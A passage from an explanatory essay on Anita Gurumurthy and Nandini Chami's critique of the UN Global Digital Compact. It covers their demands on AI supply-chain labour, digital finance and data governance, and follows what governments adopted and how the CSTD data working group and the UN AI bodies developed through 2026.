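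The charge of long-termism is the weakest part of the Forum's case on AI. The Forum named no present harm that officials had neglected because they were thinking about the far future. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe think it could happen within their lifetimes. The precautionary principle also supports them, since it calls for early action against a grave danger that experts cannot rule out. The Forum reasoned in much the same way about nuclear weapons.

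By August 2024, Gurumurthy and Chami wanted rules on how companies make AI as well as how they use it. They wrote in Bot Populi that the human rights commitments in Rev 4 protected only the users of technology. The commitments left out the workers in India, Kenya, the Philippines and Mexico who label data and moderate content for companies such as Meta and OpenAI, often without a guaranteed minimum wage. The commitments also did not address the emissions and water use of data centres, the hazardous waste from chip-making, or the use of AI to find more oil. The demand on labour was close to the UN's own thinking, since Guterres had proposed in his policy brief that international labour rights apply to every kind of work.

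Such rights are hard to enforce when a company in one country hires workers in another through a contractor. In the South Centre article, Gurumurthy and her colleagues wanted states to take responsibility for stopping their own companies from violating rights abroad. For many of the largest AI companies, that duty would fall on the United States.

Gurumurthy and Chami also wanted poorer countries to have their own AI. They wrote that Rev 4 offered these countries little more than help importing models and adapting them with local data. They cited a Meta translation model that covered 200 languages, 54 of them African. It worked poorly in several, including Amharic, and the local organisations Ghana NLP and Lesan did better. Investors nevertheless moved away from local businesses after Meta's announcement, according to the article, which gives no figures for the loss.

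They suggested creating an international research body instead of relying on such companies. It would be modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that governments fund jointly. It would have its own computers, would not have to make a profit, and would build foundation models, which are general-purpose systems that others can adapt. Gurumurthy and Chami did not say what it would cost, which countries would belong to it or who would decide how to share its computers.

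Keeping up with companies would be expensive. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But the same report found that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matched the commercial model Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Its developers achieved this by carefully selecting and cleaning their training data. A public laboratory might therefore produce good models for neglected languages or public services without matching the largest companies' spending.

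### Who would pay?

The drafters of Rev 4 looked mainly to private investors to fill the gaps in digital infrastructure. Gurumurthy and Chami thought this approach had already fallen short on internet access. Using 2023 figures from GSMA, the mobile operators' association, they wrote in Bot Populi that only 5 per cent of people lived outside mobile broadband coverage, while another 38 per cent were covered but did not use it. In Africa, the number in this second group rose between 2014 and 2020, even as coverage expanded. Cost was a large part of the problem. In 2023, more than half of the countries in sub-Saharan Africa had yet to meet a UN affordability target of a gigabyte of data a month for less than 2 per cent of average income.

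These figures show that building networks is not enough to bring people online. They do not show that private finance was at fault, since a largely market-led expansion had helped to bring coverage to 95 per cent of people. People who could not afford a phone or data would not use a publicly funded network either. The Forum asked for price caps, data allowances, public access points and support for community networks, and these proposals fit the evidence better than a general case for public money does. Guterres also thought extending supply was not enough, and called for public services that would give people a reason to go online.

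Their 2023 article has stronger evidence that private investors will not fill the gap. Gurumurthy and Chami wrote that from 2018 to 2020, development agencies drew an average of $50 billion a year from the private sector into poorer countries, but only $0.7 billion of it went to information and communications technology. These figures exclude what companies invested without the agencies' help. They added that free software does not make up for the lack of investment. African governments can use MOSIP, an open-source digital identity system, at low cost, but multinational firms have used it to win government customers while local technology companies have gained little.

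The money was to come partly from a Digital Development Tax. Gurumurthy and Chami wrote that Guterres had proposed it in *Our Common Agenda* as a compulsory contribution from the platform companies that had profited from the internet. The Global Digital Justice Forum wanted the proceeds to go into a democratically governed Digital Solidarity Fund to pay for public infrastructure in developing countries. The Forum suggested taxing digital multinationals on their market share and charging internet registries a fee on domain name sales. Gurumurthy and Chami also called for more development aid and considered a global tax on financial transactions.

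None of them set a rate, estimated the revenue or named a body to collect the tax. Market share is hard to tax because officials would first have to agree on the boundaries of each digital market. Registries could pass their fee on to anyone with a website, including small businesses in the countries the fund is supposed to help. The UN has no power to tax companies, so national parliaments would have to approve the plan, and they might prefer to keep the revenue for their own countries.

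In the United Nations policy brief, Guterres asked for an agreed share of development aid to go to digital projects and for $100 billion in pledges for connectivity by 2030. Donors can pledge money without waiting for a treaty or a new tax, but nobody can force them to pay.

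## How did she judge the Compact, and what has become of it?

Gurumurthy grew more critical as the drafts went on, but once governments had adopted the Compact, she urged civil society to use it. Early on, in the April 2024 South Centre article, she and her co-authors welcomed the Zero Draft's move beyond the internet questions of 2005 to data and AI. They called a planned UN advisory service on digital human rights "concrete and constructive", since a binding agreement on new rights in data and AI was unlikely to come soon. They also thought a scientific panel on AI would be useful as an early warning system, and approved of pressing platforms to be open about their systems and offer users redress.

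Their main complaint was that the drafters had avoided the "elephant in the room", the concentration of innovation in the United States and China. They wanted core digital infrastructure to be publicly owned, but the drafters wrote only of "shared digital systems". They also found the demands on states uneven, because the Zero Draft urged governments to pass laws on surveillance and encryption but had no firm commitment to regulate companies' effects on human rights.

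In May, IT for Change wrote that Rev 1 had "expanded the ambition" of the text but weakened its commitments on rights. By August, Gurumurthy and Chami saw Rev 4 as a return to market policies that had already failed. They acknowledged in Bot Populi that its principles were ambitious and that one promised to tackle concentrations of market power, but they found no commitments to match them.

### What governments adopted

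The AI panel survived the negotiations, but some of what she had praised in April did not. In the text the United Nations adopted, governments no longer propose to establish an advisory service. They only "acknowledge" the human rights office's efforts to give advice on request, within its existing mandate and with voluntary funding. The phrase "open data initiatives" replaced "data commons", which Gurumurthy and her co-authors had thought significant.

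Governments also kept most of the Rev 4 wording that she and Chami had criticised in August. They did not change the clause on data flows, the sentence that protects "users" from abuses, or the reference to enhanced cooperation. However, Gurumurthy and Chami's charge that poorer countries would get little more than help adapting imported AI models does not fit the adopted text, in which governments encourage partnerships that widen access to training data and computing power and "facilitate artificial intelligence model training and development". Governments attached no money to this, so she could still doubt that it would happen.

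| What Gurumurthy wanted | What governments adopted |
|---|---|
| Binding duties for companies | They "call on" companies to respect human rights, assess risks and publish reports |
| Public finance for digital infrastructure | "Innovative and blended" finance for connectivity and a call for more digital aid, with no tax and no sum |
| Benefit sharing from data | A possible subject for the CSTD working group |
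| Policy autonomy over data flows | Data should "flow with trust", subject to "applicable legal frameworks" |
| Rules on who takes part | All stakeholders, in their "respective roles and responsibilities", with no method for choosing them |
| Labour and environmental rights in AI supply chains | Cooperation on AI's "potential negative impacts" on work and the environment, with no standards for data workers |

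Policy autonomy is where the Compact came closest to what she wanted. Governments also agreed to carry out the Compact while "respecting national policies and priorities", so a country that restricts data exports can cite that wording in its defence.

The Compact is non-binding, so it could not have placed legal duties on companies, but governments could have promised to legislate. They went part of the way by committing to set up safeguards against harm to human rights from digital technology, including through due diligence (checks for risks to people's rights) and "effective oversight and remedy mechanisms". Campaigners can use this commitment to demand national laws on corporate conduct, although it has no deadline, unlike most of the Compact's other commitments.

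### "With all its imperfections"

In October 2024, Gurumurthy and Chami wrote in Bot Populi that the Compact was here "with all its imperfections" and that civil society needed a coordinated strategy to follow it up. They thought it had needed much more time. They wrote that one could even have argued for a third phase of WSIS, with full sessions and separate caucuses where civil society groups could work on each issue. But they conceded that governments could not wait too long to respond to technology that was already doing harm.

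They suggested three areas of work. On finance, they wanted campaigners to hold rich countries to the UN target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, with part of the money set aside for digital infrastructure outside the market. In 2023 the main donor countries together gave 0.37 per cent. Most donors have missed the target since the General Assembly set it in 1970, so this was the least promising of their proposals. They also referred to "overwhelming evidence" that reliance on private investors makes poor countries' debts worse, but gave no figures.

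On data, they wanted civil society to replace "interoperability" with "data justice" as the guiding idea of the CSTD working group and to prevent large companies from capturing the group. On AI, they called for a UN Human Rights Council resolution that would bring together digital rights, including the right to encryption and workers' right to know how an algorithm manages them.

Gurumurthy and Chami were harsher in *The Global Digital Compact – an "add and stir gender" déjà vu?*, an article for WACC, a network that campaigns for communication rights. They credited governments with recognising the barriers that keep women offline, the gaps in data about women and the need to train girls in science, but argued that these clauses would leave economic injustice intact. Women who label data or work in e-commerce warehouses could appeal only to companies' sense of responsibility. Governments promised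 to counter sexual violence online but put no liability on the platforms that profit from misogynistic content. They added that asking companies to be transparent so that users can give informed consent means little when a handful of firms leaves users with no real choice.

Gurumurthy and Chami's criticism about liability is accurate, since the adopted text only asks platforms to set up ways for users to report abuse. But they exaggerated when they wrote that the Compact relied "only on failed market mechanisms" for infrastructure. Governments said they would need "public, private and multilateral resources" and called for a larger share of aid to go to digital projects.

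The two had helped to write a charter of feminist demands for the Compact in March 2023. After the Compact was adopted, they judged it by another 2023 text, the Declaration on Feminist Digital Justice by DAWN and IT for Change, which calls on feminists to "repoliticize data" and "resignify intelligence". These calls set a direction but offer no wording that a negotiator could put in a clause. Their practical suggestion was to add a line of work on gender justice at the WSIS+20 review.

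Others from the Global South reached similar conclusions. *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact* (Hendrix, 2024) collected the views of seven experts. Among them, Alison Gillwald, who heads Research ICT Africa, saw "a significant erosion" of equity and redress in the final version, and of promises of international funding for anything but AI. Her organisation later joined the defenders of the multistakeholder model, so her support comes from outside Gurumurthy's coalition. But she gave the negotiators more credit than Gurumurthy did, calling it "perhaps a triumph" that they had agreed on anything amid such political tension. She also called the flawed Compact "our only hope" of mobilising the cooperation needed to reduce digital inequality.

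Carlos Correa and colleagues had already argued in a 2023 research paper for the South Centre that the Compact could have prompted national competition rules to help smaller firms in developing countries grow. They were writing before the Zero Draft, but the criticism still applies. Governments agreed that digital inclusion requires laws that "promote fair competition", yet none of their commitments mentions competition law or breaking up monopolies.

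Two of the experts in Hendrix's collection shared Gurumurthy's worry about companies writing their own rules. Jan Rydzak of the World Benchmarking Alliance, which assesses large companies, counted ten requests to technology firms and thought most would help put pressure on the industry. He objected to the one that asks companies to "co-develop industry accountability frameworks" because it sounded like self-regulation. Lauren Compere, who works for an investment firm, agreed that governments and civil society should lead in developing such frameworks.

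Komaitis, like Gurumurthy, thought the negotiators had tried to do too much too fast. But he feared the new bodies would move the debate "deeper into the UN machine", whereas she wanted roughly that.

### Who sits on the data working group?

Gurumurthy and Chami warned in August 2024 that large technology companies might claim a seat in the CSTD working group, because the Compact had no rules on representation. In March 2025 the commission's bureau decided on 27 states and 27 other members. UNCTAD's *Working group on data governance at all levels* lists eight members from civil society, including Gurumurthy, eight from business, seven from academia and four from the technical community. The business members include representatives of Microsoft, Alibaba, the online retailer Zalando and the International Chamber of Commerce.

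Her warning partly came true. Two of the world's largest technology companies have seats, but Google, Amazon and Meta have none, and business holds only 8 of the 54 seats, the same number as civil society.

Business did better when the group divided up its work. In July 2025 members created four tracks, each led by one government and one other member. According to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*, the chair and vice-chairs chose the leaders from more than twenty nominations:

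| Track | Government | Other co-leader |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Tanzania | Alejandro Saucedo, Zalando |
| Interoperability | Indonesia | Renata Ávila, Open Knowledge Foundation |
| Benefit sharing | Brazil | Nick Ashton-Hart, APCO Worldwide |
| Data flows | Ecuador | Wendy Hall, University of Southampton |

Business members helped lead two tracks, including the one on benefit sharing, one of Gurumurthy's main demands. APCO Worldwide is a public affairs consultancy. But all four governments were from developing countries, and the leaders' job was to gather and present other people's views.

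In Digital Watch's account, the strongest resistance came from a government, the United States. At the first meeting, in May 2025, it opposed a reference to the Sustainable Development Goals in the terms of reference. It argued that data governance was up to each state, and that the group should share information and build skills instead of writing universal principles. It also insisted on consensus for everything the group published, even summaries of members' disagreements, which would have let a single member keep a dispute off the record.

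The American argument shows a problem with Gurumurthy's position. She wants countries to be free to set their own rules on data, but a government can invoke the same freedom to block common rules that would restrain its country's powerful companies.

Members settled the dispute over wording in July by simply citing the Compact's paragraph on the group. They agreed to work by consensus. If they cannot reach it, the chair is to describe the differing views in a note without saying which side has the majority.

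### What has the group produced?

In August 2025 Gurumurthy (2025) answered the benefit-sharing track's questionnaire in *Track 3 Survey Responses*. She also gave a presentation at the group's fourth meeting. Some of the points she had been making since 2024 appeared in the secretariat's summaries of submissions from members and observers, which the group had not agreed as recommendations. The summary on interoperability, drawn from 31 contributions, included the concern that common arrangements could lower data protection standards and strengthen dominant companies. The summary on data flows included the concern that unequal power could let outsiders extract data from developing countries.

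In *Why a cross-track approach is necessary*, a January submission, Gurumurthy (2026) argued that dividing the work into tracks hid the questions common to all of them, above all who controls data and who profits from it. She objected to submissions from Canada, Finland and the International Chamber of Commerce that, in her reading, treated privacy and consent as sufficient protection. She proposed adding collective rights to individual ones, including a community's right to opt out of a dataset, and narrowing trade secret protection for companies that hold data.

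She was also more precise about interoperability than she had been in 2024. She now proposed "bounded openness", in which systems can exchange data but the law limits what people may use it for. In shared pools of health or farm data, users would have to keep the data traceable and return some of its value to the public. She cited the African Union's data policy framework as a way to combine national control with regional exchange.

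Gurumurthy supported collective rights by citing a submission from Iran, which argued that societies as well as individuals have rights over the data they generate. She did not mention there that a government could use such a right to justify taking data about its critics. She also cited a safer example from Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, which had argued that individual consent cannot protect the knowledge of Indigenous and other communities.

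Another of Gurumurthy's demands reappeared in a brief on AI from the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data. The Partnership's Claire Melamed is a vice-chair of the working group, of which Gurumurthy is also a member. The Partnership circulated the brief after members had received the first draft of the group's report. It proposed minimum standards for the people who label and clean training data, and a way for them to share in the value they create. Governments had left such standards out of the Compact, so the working group could achieve something that the negotiators did not. The brief also favoured common technical standards while leaving each country free to regulate, which is close to Gurumurthy's view.

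UN CSTD's *Terms of Reference* (2025) required only "a report on its progress" for the General Assembly's eighty-first session, and the work fell behind schedule. Members had planned to hold their sixth meeting in April 2026, before the commission's annual session. According to UNCTAD's *6th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*, it took place in June, with the first draft of the report on the agenda. UNCTAD scheduled a seventh for 8 and 9 September. The working group's chair, Peter Major, had died in 2025, and the bureau nominated a Brazilian ambassador, Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota, as interim chair.

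When the Assembly's session opened later that month, the group was still preparing its report. UNCTAD's *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* lists another round of work on it for 4 and 5 November. The group has not missed its deadline, because the session runs until September 2027. But two years after the Compact, governments had not yet received a recommendation on sharing the benefits of data.

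### The AI bodies, the fund and the IGF

The General Assembly agreed on the terms of the scientific panel and the global dialogue in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts serving in a personal capacity. The Assembly planned dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Gurumurthy and Chami had complained that the Compact did not explain how consultations with companies and others would relate to governments' talks on these terms. Governments made the final decision, as Gurumurthy would have wanted.

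Both bodies are now at work, though neither can impose rules on a company. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, reported that the panel had delivered its first report and that the co-chairs of the July dialogue had made interoperability a central theme of their summary. Schoemaker, who leads work on digital technology at a United Nations University research centre, approved of that choice, but Gurumurthy had wanted the UN to stop treating interoperability as a goal in itself.

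The money has been slower to arrive. In the Compact, governments asked Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options" to build AI skills and capacity in developing countries. By September 2026 this had led to a proposal for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI. Gurumurthy and Chami had supported a fund in October 2024, but they wanted it financed by new public money, such as revenue from the Digital Development Tax. The UN has also started a network to build AI capacity, with centres nominated in more than twenty countries.

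The WSIS+20 review gave the IGF a permanent mandate in December 2025, but not decision-making power or the dedicated funding that Gurumurthy had asked for. The permanent mandate does not settle enhanced cooperation either. Schoemaker's list of the digital bodies and projects that the next Secretary-General will inherit in January 2027 includes none set up for that purpose.

Governments have also been building forums outside the UN. In July 2026 China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and the United States leads Pax Silica, a group that coordinates the supply of materials for AI computing. Schoemaker pointed out that such groups choose their own members, so countries with little to offer may have to accept terms that others set. This supports Gurumurthy's case for making decisions at the UN, where every state has a seat.

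Schoemaker did not want a new institution to connect the existing arrangements, though, and wrote that nobody was asking for one. In 2023, Gurumurthy and Chami had proposed something close to that, a specialised agency to coordinate the UN's digital work. Schoemaker preferred that poorer countries get funding to send experts to the talks, and that governments review one another's conduct, as they already do on human rights.

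Governments can consider such changes when they review the Compact at a high-level meeting in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Before then, two co-facilitators, one each from a developed and a developing country, will lead talks on how to run the meeting. Schoemaker warned that if governments define the meeting's scope narrowly, they will check progress on the Compact's own paragraphs and ignore the forums that have grown up around it.
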